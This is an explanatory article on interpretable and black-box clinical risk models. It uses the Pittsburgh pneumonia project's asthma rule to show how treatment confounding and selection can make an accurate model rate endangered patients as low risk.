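# Interpretable and black-box models in clinical decision support, and the risk of recommending too little care

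## What is a clinical risk model, and what makes one interpretable?

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, breathing rate and blood results, to estimate the probability of a later event, such as death within 30 days. Hospitals and clinics use these models to help decide whom to admit, send home or offer extra help. Some models are short enough to work out on paper, while others involve thousands of multiplications that nobody can follow. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether doctors should rely on models they can't follow. Much of the argument is about the danger that a model that predicts well on the records of past patients may still assign a low risk to people who need urgent treatment.

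The models usually reach the doctor through *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or a recommendation to help decide on care. *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia* (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term both for programs that match a patient against a written guideline and for programs built by machine learning, where a computer derives the formula from past cases. It also supports using the software because most doctors cannot recall the standard British pneumonia score, and they record it for only about a quarter of patients at the first review. After one American system began to calculate an adapted version automatically, emergency departments treated significantly more pneumonia patients as outpatients.

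### From probability to recommendation

Margaret, an invented patient, is 72 and comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. She is taking 32 breaths a minute. Her blood pressure and blood urea are normal, she is not confused, and she has a history of asthma. Her doctor has to choose a *level of care*, which is how intensively staff look after a patient. The levels range from self-care at home to intensive care, and those in between include a hospital ward and a virtual ward, where hospital staff monitor the patient at home.

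The British score, CURB65, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Margaret has two points. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, estimates that patients with two points have a 3% to 15% risk of death. Under its 2025 recommendations, doctors should consider a virtual ward, same-day emergency care, hospital treatment at home or an ordinary hospital bed for these patients. A score of one would suggest discharge, and a score of three would suggest admission, perhaps with a referral to critical care. Asthma does not affect the score, though under the guideline doctors should also use their judgement and bear other illnesses in mind.

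A statistical model can replace the wide band with a single figure, say 12%. To turn that figure into a recommendation, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the probability at or above which the software recommends the more intensive option. The choice depends on how bad it would be to recommend too little care and how bad it would be to recommend too much.

If the hospital sends Margaret home when she needs a bed, that is *under-triage*, which means assigning a patient a lower level of care than the patient needs. The opposite error, over-triage, gives a bed to someone who would have recovered at home. Over-triage also does harm. Hatton and colleagues mention infections caught in hospital and the expense, and most patients would rather be at home. But a patient admitted needlessly can usually leave the next day, whereas a patient whose breathing fails at home may die before help comes.

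Let *p* be the chance that Margaret will come to serious harm at home, *B* the benefit of admitting her if she would, and *H* the harm of admitting her if she would not. Admission is worth it on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, this threshold is 10%.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same 10% threshold to women with an ovarian tumour, where it means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. When researchers asked clinicians in different countries what threshold they would use, the answers ranged from 5% (nineteen needless operations for each useful one) to 40% (three for every two). Experts can therefore agree about a patient's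 risk and still disagree about what to do. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a method with two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test first when the risk is in between.

Pneumonia fits this scheme less neatly than a tumour does. A tumour is malignant or benign before the surgeon decides anything, but death from pneumonia comes after the choice of where to treat the patient and partly depends on it. Hatton and colleagues object to severity scores on related grounds. They argue that the risk of death is a crude guide to how much a patient stands to gain or lose from being in hospital, which is what matters.

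### Log odds and the reading of a weight

Many clinical models are logistic regressions, which add up contributions from the patient's characteristics to get the *log odds* of an event, also known as the risk score. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An even chance has log odds of 0, and less likely events have negative log odds. The odds equal *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log odds, and the probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. For example, log odds of −3 give odds of 0.050 and a probability of 4.7%, while log odds of −2 give odds of 0.135 and a probability of 11.9%.

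Here is an invented model for Margaret, where each item in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if not:

log odds of death = −4 + 1 × (aged 65 or over) + 1 × (30 or more breaths a minute) + 1.5 × (confused)

Margaret's total is −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, so her risk is 11.9%. With a threshold of 10%, the software recommends admitting her. If she were breathing normally, her total would be −3 and her risk 4.7%, and the software would recommend sending her home.

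The numbers 1, 1 and 1.5 are *weights*, and each can be read separately. A weight of 1 on fast breathing means that fast breathing multiplies the predicted odds of death by 2.7 in every patient. The change in percentage points depends on the patient's starting risk; a patient at 50% would move to 73%. A weight describes an association given the other inputs in the model, and doesn't measure what would happen if somebody changed that one input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since these affect both who gets vaccinated and who falls ill.

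A neural network with a hidden layer first combines the inputs into intermediate quantities, called hidden units, and then computes the risk from those. For example, a small network might have two hidden units. The first is (aged 65 or over) + (fast breathing) − 1, and the second is (fast breathing) − (aged 65 or over). Either unit is set to 0 if its result is negative. The log odds are −4, plus 2 times the first unit, minus 0.5 times the second. For Margaret, fast breathing raises the log odds from −4 to −2. For a 40-year-old, it lowers them from −4 to −4.5. Fast breathing has a weight of +1 in both units, but its effect on the risk depends on the patient's age, so no single number in the network is "the weight of fast breathing".

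It takes a minute to work out how a neural network uses two inputs. A network with 46 inputs and 20 hidden units is much harder to understand, because it has 920 weights in the first layer alone and the effect of any input can depend on all the others.

### Training, testing, AUC and calibration

Developers fit a model's weights to a *training set* of past patients with known outcomes, then check the model on a *test set* of patients left out of the fitting. For example, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, split the records of 14,199 people with pneumonia into 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. A split like this checks the model on patients similar to those in the training set. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish it from external validation, which uses patients from another place, period or setting.

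The most commonly reported result of testing a risk model is its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two patients in a test set died and three survived, they form six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A model that gives the patient who died the higher risk in five of those pairs has an AUC of 0.83.

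The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. But Margaret's predicted risk would fall from 11.9% to 0.12%, and she and almost everyone else would be sent home.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk that had almost the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the first selected 110 men in every 1,000 for treatment and the second selected 206, because the second overestimated the risk. When a model underestimates risk, patients go without treatment they need. Developers of machine learning models still often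 leave calibration out of their reports, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for heart surgery.

Even good calibration only means that predicted risks are correct on average across a group. If 50 patients with a true risk of 4% and 50 with a true risk of 16% all get a prediction of 10%, about ten of the hundred will die, and a calibration check will show no error. Predicting the correct risk for every combination of patient characteristics would be a much stronger property, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian.

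### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

An *interpretable model* is one that a person can read and check directly, such as a short rule list or a model that adds up separate terms. Margaret's formula is one. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a real example, a seven-line list of rules for the one-year risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Its developers derived it from data on 12,586 patients. The first line gives a risk of 58.9% for anyone over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body. If a line does not apply, the reader goes on to the next, and a patient who reaches the last line has a risk of 8.7%.

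A *black-box model* is one that is too complex for a person to follow, or whose workings its owner keeps secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes both meanings. If a company sold Margaret's formula without disclosing the weights, it would be a black box to the hospital, but the company could fix that by publishing four numbers. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would do little to help doctors understand it, because the network would still be too complex to follow.

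A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces after training. In Margaret's case, it might be a small chart next to her risk, with fast breathing and age as the largest bars. The chart could look just like a printout of the terms in the logistic regression, which is probably why people confuse the two. But the regression calculates its result from those terms, −4 + 1 + 1, while the bars come from a second calculation that may approximate the black-box model well or poorly. Rudin argues that the explanation cannot match the model everywhere, since a perfect copy would make the original model unnecessary.

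None of this gives a sharp test for when a model counts as interpretable, and Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through all of it in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each part makes sense alone. A logistic regression with 500 meaningful inputs is decomposable but hardly simulatable, and Lipton says that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. Researchers still use these categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions, so that a person can follow them. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends more on its size and inputs than on the type of model it is.

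It also matters whether someone reads the whole model or only one prediction, which Murdoch and colleagues note are usually called global and local interpretability. Margaret's breakdown contains terms for her age and her breathing, but none for confusion, because she is not confused. If a programmer had entered the confusion weight as −1.5 by mistake, her prediction and its breakdown would be the same, and the doctor at her bedside would have no way to notice. Anyone who read the whole formula would see the error and might refuse to use the model. For Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that would be a success for interpretability, because a readable model lets people decide whether or not to trust it.

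### Patterns that mislead

Errors that come from the data are harder to deal with than a wrong sign typed by a programmer. A *spurious pattern* is a regularity in the training data that misleads people who use the model to make a decision, even if the pattern is statistically real.

Some spurious patterns appear in the training data only by chance. Suppose patients who arrived on Tuesdays happened to die less often in the training set. A flexible model trained on too few patients may give Tuesday a negative weight. Statisticians call this overfitting, and a test set is a good way to detect it because the pattern is unlikely to recur among new patients.

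Other patterns are real but still a bad guide to treatment. Caruana and colleagues found a lower risk of death among patients with no recorded urea measurement, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. The missing measurement helps a model predict, but a doctor who skipped the test to save time would lower the patient's calculated risk without making the patient any safer. Asthma was also associated with a lower risk of death in the pneumonia records, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively. A test set drawn from those records contains the same pattern, so a model that uses the pattern scores better.

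Suppose Margaret's model also had a weight of −1 for asthma. Her log odds would fall from −2 to −3 and her risk from 11.9% to 4.7%, and the software would recommend sending her home. The 4.7% might be quite accurate for a woman like her who gets the intensive treatment that patients with asthma got in the past, but it would be little help in estimating her risk at home.

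## What happened in the pneumonia project of the 1990s?

Margaret's asthma weight is invented, but the pattern behind it comes from a real project at the University of Pittsburgh. In the popular version, a neural network learned that asthma protects people with pneumonia, and the researchers noticed just in time. The project's main papers, from 1995, 1997 and 2005, cover error rates and costs in detail but mention asthma only in lists of inputs. The account of the asthma problem that later writers usually cite appeared in 2015, about twenty years afterwards. The popular version therefore mixes what the researchers published at the time with what one of them recalled much later, and retelling has introduced some errors.

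### The aim and the records

The Cost-Effective Health Care project brought together doctors and machine learning researchers to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. In 1995, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described the tool they had in mind in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A doctor who was unsure whether to admit a patient would consult the model, which would ideally use only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. The group therefore wanted a readable model from the start, but the reason they gave was ease of use, not catching errors.

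*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) draws on records that a company called MediQual had collected from 78 hospitals in 23 American states, mainly to compare death rates between hospitals. The records covered patients discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. The study included 14,199 adults with pneumonia, all of whom had been admitted to hospital. It excluded people with HIV and people who had been in hospital during the week before admission. About 11% of the patients died: 1,091 of the 9,847 in the training set and 451 of the 4,352 in the test set.

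Clinicians on the project chose 46 inputs, including asthma. For each finding, MediQual's staff recorded the most abnormal result from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some inputs may describe a patient's condition after the doctor had decided to admit them. Findings that were normal and findings that nobody had measured both went into the database as zero.

### A rule learner that weighs its errors

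Ambrosino and colleagues built their model in two stages. First, a program called RL (Rule Learner) searched the training records for rules of the form "if the patient has these findings, the patient is low risk" (or high risk). One rule classed patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Another classed anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk.

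A second program, OP (Optimizer), then chose which rules to keep. It took the strongest rule first. It then recalculated the strength of the others, giving more weight to patients whom the chosen rules still misclassified, and added the strongest to the list. It repeated this many times, then cut off the ordered list at the point where the rules' total error on the training set, weighted by seriousness, was lowest.

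When rules disagreed about a patient, OP added up the strengths on each side and chose the class with the larger total. Suppose, using made-up strengths, that one rule puts Margaret in the high-risk class because of her fast breathing (0.7) and another puts her in the low-risk class because of her normal blood pressure (0.4). She counts as high risk. If there is also a rule that asthma means low risk (0.4), she counts as low risk, by 0.8 to 0.7. OP treated ties, and patients to whom no rule applied, as high risk.

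The costs came from a small table called a misclassification matrix. Correct answers cost nothing. Calling a survivor high risk cost 1 point, and calling a patient low risk who then died cost more, by a ratio that the researchers varied from 1 to 80. They learned a new set of rules for each ratio. These are four of the results that Ambrosino and colleagues report for the test set:

| Cost ratio | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Overall accuracy |
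|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) | 0.899 |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 (3.0%) | 0.736 |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) | 0.446 |
| 80 | 287 | 1 (0.3%) | 0.169 |

With a ratio of 1, the rules classified 89.9% of patients correctly, but they put 422 of the 451 patients who died in the low-risk class. Calling every patient low risk would have been almost as accurate, since 89.6% of them survived.

With a ratio of 30, the rules classified 1,521 patients as low risk, of whom 1,506 survived and 15 died. They classified the other 2,831 as high risk, of whom 436 died and 2,395 survived. The rules were therefore right for 1,506 + 436 = 1,942 of 4,352 patients, or 44.6%, which is worse than random guessing with a coin. But their total penalty was only 15 × 30 + 2,395 = 2,845 points. On the same scale, the rules learned with a ratio of 1 would get 422 × 30 + 18 = 12,678 points, and classifying every patient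 as high risk would get 3,901.

A ratio of 30 to 1 gives a threshold of 1/31, or about 3.2%, by the same reasoning as for Margaret's admission. The project's clinicians thought that a usable model should have a death rate of about 1% among the patients it classified as low risk. The rules for a ratio of 30 met that standard and selected 35% of the patients as candidates for home treatment.

The group was therefore well aware of under-triage, and by 1995 it had already rejected overall accuracy as a measure of success. I think this deserves more attention than it gets, because the asthma problem arose even though the group had taken care to avoid exactly this kind of error. But their safeguard was based on deaths in hospital, so they had to assume that patients who rarely died there would do just as well at home, a weakness they pointed out themselves.

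### Eight methods with similar results

In the 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on the same patients. The methods included logistic regression, the rule learner, a neural network, and a method that found the 400 most similar patients in the training set and counted how many had died. For each method, the researchers took roughly the 10% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, then the lowest 20%, and so on up to 60%, and checked how many had died.

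The methods did about equally well. At the 10% level, or about 435 patients, all but one of the models had only one or two deaths in the group. The exception, a network of probabilities that left out age, could not pick out so small a group. At the 30% level, every model had an error rate below 1.5%. Across the whole range, no two models' error rates differed by more than one percentage point. At the 30% level, a difference of one percentage point would be 13 deaths among about 1,300 people, but the test set was too small to establish differences of this size. The researchers estimated that telling the other models apart from logistic regression would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the model and the level.

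The models differed much more in size. One version of logistic regression used nine inputs and ten numbers, and the researchers had already tried converting it to paper. The neural network had about 600 weights. The rule sets had between 90 and 427 rules each, with an average of 475 separate conditions per set. Nobody could hold a whole rule set in mind, so by Lipton's definitions the rule sets were decomposable but hardly simulatable. Their advantage over the network was that a doctor could read a single rule and object to it, which wasn't possible with a single weight.

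Cooper and colleagues made a similar point when they described the neural network. They called its black-box nature a weakness, because it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to add medical knowledge that isn't in the training data. They were speaking generally and didn't connect this weakness with asthma or any other error, or say that they had ruled the network out.

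### The asthma rule

The account of the rule comes mainly from Rich Caruana, who co-authored the 1997 and 2005 papers and says in a Microsoft Research podcast that he trained the neural network himself. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner found, on one of the project's two datasets, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the rule turned up one night and that the researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because people with asthma get treatment sooner and more aggressively.

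The pattern itself is well supported. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to the 14,199 inpatients two decades later, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. They also thank two members of the original project, Michael Fine and Greg Cooper, for help with the pneumonia data and model, so the account comes from a paper that had at least some input from people who were there.

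The explanation is less certain. In the 2015 version, patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. In the 2017 version, the doctors said that these patients had probably gone into hospital at once, "or possibly even" to intensive care, and that they may also have sought help earlier because they pay attention to their breathing. The 46 inputs don't include admission to intensive care, and none of these papers reports how many patients with asthma went there. The doctors' explanation is probably right, but they offered it at a meeting, and retellings that present it as a finding from the data overstate the evidence.

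The same goes for the claim that the neural network learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues inferred that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network certainly had too. It's a good inference, since the network had asthma as an input and was flexible enough to use it, and they report that logistic regression had also learned the pattern. The obvious check would have been to change the asthma input from "yes" to "no" for some patients and see whether their predicted risk went up, but none of the papers reports that anyone did this.

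Even the wording of the rule is probably a paraphrase. Caruana and colleagues print it as a formula in which asthma implies lower risk, but the rules that Ambrosino and colleagues published classify a patient as "low risk" or "high risk" and do not compare groups.

### Why the researchers rejected the network

The asthma error alone would not have ruled out the neural network. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers could have retrained the network without the patients who had asthma, removed asthma from the inputs, or recorded every patient with asthma as having died so that the network would learn to rate them as high risk. Any of the three might have kept people with asthma from being sent home, though Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the last would have mixed up the care patients received with their outcomes.

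The researchers were worried about the errors they had not found. They knew about the asthma problem only because another program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules. The network was more accurate than the rules, so it might have learned other patterns that the rules had missed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example. If hospitals treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, these women may die less often than other patients, and a network could learn to recommend sending them home. This example is hypothetical. The inpatient dataset had no input for pregnancy, although the project's other dataset did.

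The project had planned a clinical trial, and the network was a strong candidate for it because it was the most accurate model. The researchers decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see the weight and set it to zero or make it positive. Caruana and colleagues don't say who decided to use only readable models, or when. Caruana says "we", and the 1997 and 2005 papers don't mention the decision.

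There is no known case of the neural network or the asthma rule harming a patient. The researchers never used the network to decide anyone's care, and nothing in the project's papers supports some retellings that suggest hospitals sent people with asthma home on a computer's advice. The case is evidence that a dangerous pattern can get into an accurate model, but we can't infer from it how often such patterns reach patients, or how many doctors would follow a recommendation to send home someone with pneumonia and asthma.

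### Two datasets and one large gap

Caruana and colleagues illustrate how much accuracy the project gave up by citing one dataset on which the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. These figures match the results that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* for a different and much smaller group. They do not refer to the 14,199 inpatients.

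That group consisted of 2,287 patients who came to five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between October 1991 and March 1994. Unlike the earlier dataset, it included people treated at home. The researchers trained eleven models on 1,601 patients and tested them on the other 686. They also changed what the models predicted to a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, admission to intensive care for one of several emergencies, or a severe complication. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, including 34 who died.

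The best model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.863. In training, it learned to predict the dire outcome along with related facts that doctors find out only later, such as length of stay and cost of treatment. Caruana and colleagues call the project's best networks "multitask" networks, which fits this design. The network in the 1997 paper had a single output. The final model in 2005 averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each, which made it far harder to interpret than the earlier one.

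Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 patients, but this may understate what the method could do. It reached 0.829 with only 800 patients and 0.828 with 1,200. The researchers suspected that the drop came from the way the full model selected its 102 inputs. A model that gets so much worse with more data does not represent readable models well. The network's lead shrinks from 0.089 to 0.034 if it is measured against the 0.829.

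The rule learner in the same study was also readable, and it performed better than logistic regression. It produced 35 rules that used 22 inputs and had an AUC of 0.851. A simple Bayes model, which treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence and combines them, reached 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the network. On these patients, a group that insisted on a readable model would have lost 0.012 of AUC by choosing the rules, and about seven times as much by choosing logistic regression.

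Caruana and colleagues put the neural network's AUC for the 14,199 inpatients at about 0.02 above that of logistic regression. The table they cite gives AUCs of 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.858 for their own additive model, but it has no entry for a neural network. The 1997 paper reports error rates instead of AUCs, so neither paper gives the network's exact AUC.

Neither the 35 rules nor the logistic regression of 2005 used asthma as an input, even though the dataset recorded it. The additive model later found the asthma pattern among the inpatients, so the original rule most likely came from them too. If so, the asthma rule and the AUCs of 0.86 and 0.77, the two best-known parts of the story, come from different patients and different outcomes. A summary that combines them makes it seem that the researchers rejected a much more accurate model because of an error in the same data,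 when the accuracy gap in the data with the error was small.

### The case for the network in 2005

The 2005 paper also fits poorly with the popular version. In it, Caruana and eleven co-authors argue for using the model with the highest predictive performance. Their argument depends on an estimate of what the neural network could save.

The researchers set the network's threshold so that about 1% of the patients it would treat at home had a dire outcome. At this setting it would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. The doctors had treated 280 at home, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network would therefore have admitted 42.6% of patients, compared with the doctors' 59.2%, without sending home more patients who had a dire outcome.

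Next, the researchers applied the difference to the whole country. About 1,256,000 people a year came to American emergency departments with pneumonia. Treating one in hospital cost about $7,096 more than treating one at home, in 1994 dollars. Admitting 16.6% fewer of them would save 1,256,000 × 0.166 × $7,096, or about $1.479 billion a year. Cooper and colleagues concluded that even small improvements in prediction could save a great deal of money, so it was worth looking for better models.

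They called the estimate preliminary and listed the assumptions behind it, including that doctors would follow the model's advice and would not lose their skills by relying on it. They also wanted an experimental study to check the effects on patients and costs. But the list did not mention whether anyone could interpret the network. Someone who knew only this paper would think the network was the leading candidate for use, and would not know that the same project had once considered a network too dangerous.

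The two accounts can both be true. Testing a network on old records is harmless, and someone can recommend further research on a model without being ready to use it on patients. The twelve authors may also have disagreed about how much readability mattered. Still, the reasons for rejecting the network were not mentioned in 2005, so the evidence for them is what Caruana said later. A document from the 1990s that recorded them would help.

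Doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home, and these 132 mattered most for the savings. Cooper and colleagues assumed that they would have done equally well at home, but acknowledged that nobody could know. By subtraction from the published numbers, three of the 132 (2.3%) had a dire outcome even with hospital care, compared with two of the 262 (0.8%) whom both the doctors and the network would have treated at home. Five events are far too few to prove anything, but the doctors may have seen something in the 132 patients that the network missed.

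## Why can an accurate model rate endangered patients as safe?

The Pittsburgh researchers could not know how the 132 patients would have done at home, because a medical record contains only the outcome of the care a patient received. If a doctor admits Margaret and she survives, her record doesn't show whether she would have survived at home. A model trained on thousands of such records learns how often patients died after the care their doctors chose. This death rate can be far lower than it would have been without that care.

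*Treatment confounding* occurs when past outcomes reflect the treatment patients received as well as how ill they were. Good treatment makes a dangerous condition look mild in the records. A model trained on those records may accurately predict how patients do when treated, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment.

### Two different risks

A model trained on hospital records estimates

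P(death | findings, care as given in the past),

where the vertical bar means "given". A doctor who is thinking of sending someone home needs

P(death | findings, if sent home).

The first quantity is an average over the treatments that past patients with those findings received. Suppose 80% of them went to intensive care, where 5% died, and 20% went to an ordinary ward, where 10% died. The model learns a risk of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. The risk at home doesn't enter the calculation, because none of these patients went home.

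The threshold for admitting Margaret, *H* / (*B* + *H*), is meant for her risk of serious harm at home. If the software compares it with her risk under past care instead, the recommendation will be wrong whenever the two risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Cooper and colleagues recognised the gap in 1997 and assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death when treated in hospital "would also have a very low probability of death if treated at home". The ideal data for accurate predictions would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they considered such a trial unethical. It would probably send home some severely ill people whom doctors would have admitted and who would have done better in hospital.

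The assumption is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with mild pneumonia, who is at low risk at home or in hospital. It fails for patients whose risk is low because they are in hospital. Patients with asthma are a clear example, if the project's doctors were right about why they survived.

### A thousand patients with asthma

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with pneumonia and asthma, 5% die under the intensive care that hospitals have always given them, but 20% would die at home. A developer trains a model on the hospital records, and the hospital then sends home anyone whose predicted risk of death is below 6%.

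The model gives these patients a 5% risk of death. In the past, 50 of every 1,000 died, so the prediction is calibrated. But 5% is below the threshold, so the hospital sends them all home, and expected deaths rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000.

The hospital might also have 1,000 patients without asthma whose risk is 5% both in hospital and at home. Sending them home would cause no extra deaths, and most of them would prefer it. Their predicted risk is the same as that of the patients with asthma, so a doctor who sees only the prediction cannot tell the two groups apart.

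Even careful testing on past records would not catch this. Suppose the developer had set aside the records of 300 of the patients with asthma as a test set. The model predicts 15 deaths among them, and about 15 occurred, because these patients, like those in the training data, had intensive care. The records don't include the extra deaths that would occur if such patients were sent home, since those deaths haven't happened yet.

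A safer model would do worse on this test. If it gave the same patients their true home risk of 20%, it would predict 60 deaths in the test set, four times the number that occurred, and the developer would probably reject it as badly calibrated.

A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%. External validation at another hospital would not reveal the problem either if that hospital also treated asthma intensively. If it didn't, more patients with asthma would die there than the model predicted, and the discrepancy might prompt someone to investigate.

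### Who gets into the records

If hospitals admit people with asthma when they are less ill than other patients, asthma could also look protective in hospital records, even without any effect of treatment. This is a selection problem, because it depends on which patients get into the data.

Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without come to emergency departments with pneumonia. In each group, half the cases are severe and half are mild. The risk of death is 12% for severe cases and 2% for mild ones, and neither asthma nor the place of treatment changes these risks. As a precaution, doctors admit everyone with asthma, but they admit only the severe cases among people without it.

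| Group | Admitted | Deaths in hospital | Death rate in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 500 severe | 60 | 12% |
| With asthma | 500 severe, 500 mild | 60 + 10 = 70 | 7% |

Asthma appears to cut the risk by almost half. A model trained on these inpatients would underestimate the risk for a person with asthma and severe pneumonia, predicting 7% instead of 12%.

If the records described severity fully, the model could compare equally severe cases, and the apparent benefit of asthma would disappear. Selection therefore misleads a model only through differences that the records omit or describe badly. The Pittsburgh project's inpatient database could miss such differences because it stored unmeasured findings as normal.

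Selection and treatment confounding can occur together, but they need different solutions. Adding the patients whom doctors treated at home would correct the selection problem, because the data would then include the mild cases without asthma. But if every patient with asthma still went to intensive care, treatment confounding would remain, because the larger dataset would contain no more information about how these patients would do at home.

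### Was the usual explanation measured or inferred?

The explanation that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because they received more intensive care is an inference. The project's papers don't report how many of these patients went to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for their claim that the patients' risk is much higher outside hospital. They are more careful about similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain in the same data. They only suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns, and they recommend further investigation before anyone changes the model.

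Evidence from studies of other patients is mixed. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found that patients with asthma were younger than other pneumonia patients but had similar outcomes. This finding doesn't support a general rule that asthma is associated with lower risk. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, described the effect of chronic lung disease on pneumonia outcomes as not well established.

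The claim about intensive care is the easiest to check. *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011) compared intensive care admissions among residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who had serious infections with pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, between 1964 and 1983. It found no significant difference between people with and without asthma, but only 11 of the patients had asthma, far too few to settle the question.

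We have better evidence that doctors treat hospitalized patients with asthma differently, though it comes from influenza. Among Americans hospitalized with influenza during the 2009 pandemic, 61% of those with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of those without, according to *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*. The two groups were about equally likely to get antiviral drugs.

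Influenza researchers have also examined whether hospitals admit people with asthma more readily. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* summarises a clinical study by Myles and colleagues that found no sign of this. Patients with and without asthma were equally likely to have pneumonia on arrival, and those with asthma were more likely to have severe trouble breathing.

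A comparison within intensive care also casts doubt on admission as the whole explanation for asthma patients' lower death rate. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among patients with severe sepsis, 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Both groups were in intensive care, so a difference in who was admitted can't explain the gap. But these are raw death rates, and differences in age or in how early patients arrived could explain it.

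The results for COVID-19 are mixed. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven studies with 10,136 patients and found no clear association between asthma and death in hospital (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10). *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* lists individual studies with conflicting results. In one, 7.8% of patients with asthma died, compared with 2.8% of patients without it. In another, 3.1% of patients with asthma died, compared with 5.4% of the others.

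The choice of comparison group can also reverse the result. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, a national cohort study, found that people with both asthma and pneumonia had a death rate 56% higher than a control group without asthma. But the control group did not consist of pneumonia patients, so the 56% difference includes the effect of pneumonia itself.

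Asthma itself, or the medicine people take for it, may also protect against dying of pneumonia. Myles and colleagues thought that steroids taken before admission partly explained the better outcomes of patients with asthma. But Terraneo and colleagues found that long-term use of inhaled steroids made no difference to outcomes among their patients with asthma. If the protection were real, some of it would continue at home, and the asthma rule would be partly right.

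None of these figures shows how people with asthma and pneumonia would do at home. I think the doctors' explanation is still the most likely one for the 1980s records, but the case for caution doesn't depend on it. A low death rate in hospital could come from treatment, selection or real protection, and if it came from either of the first two, sending patients home because of it would be dangerous.

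### Right for an insurer, wrong for a doctor

The invented model's 5% is the right number for some purposes. In the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the original pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

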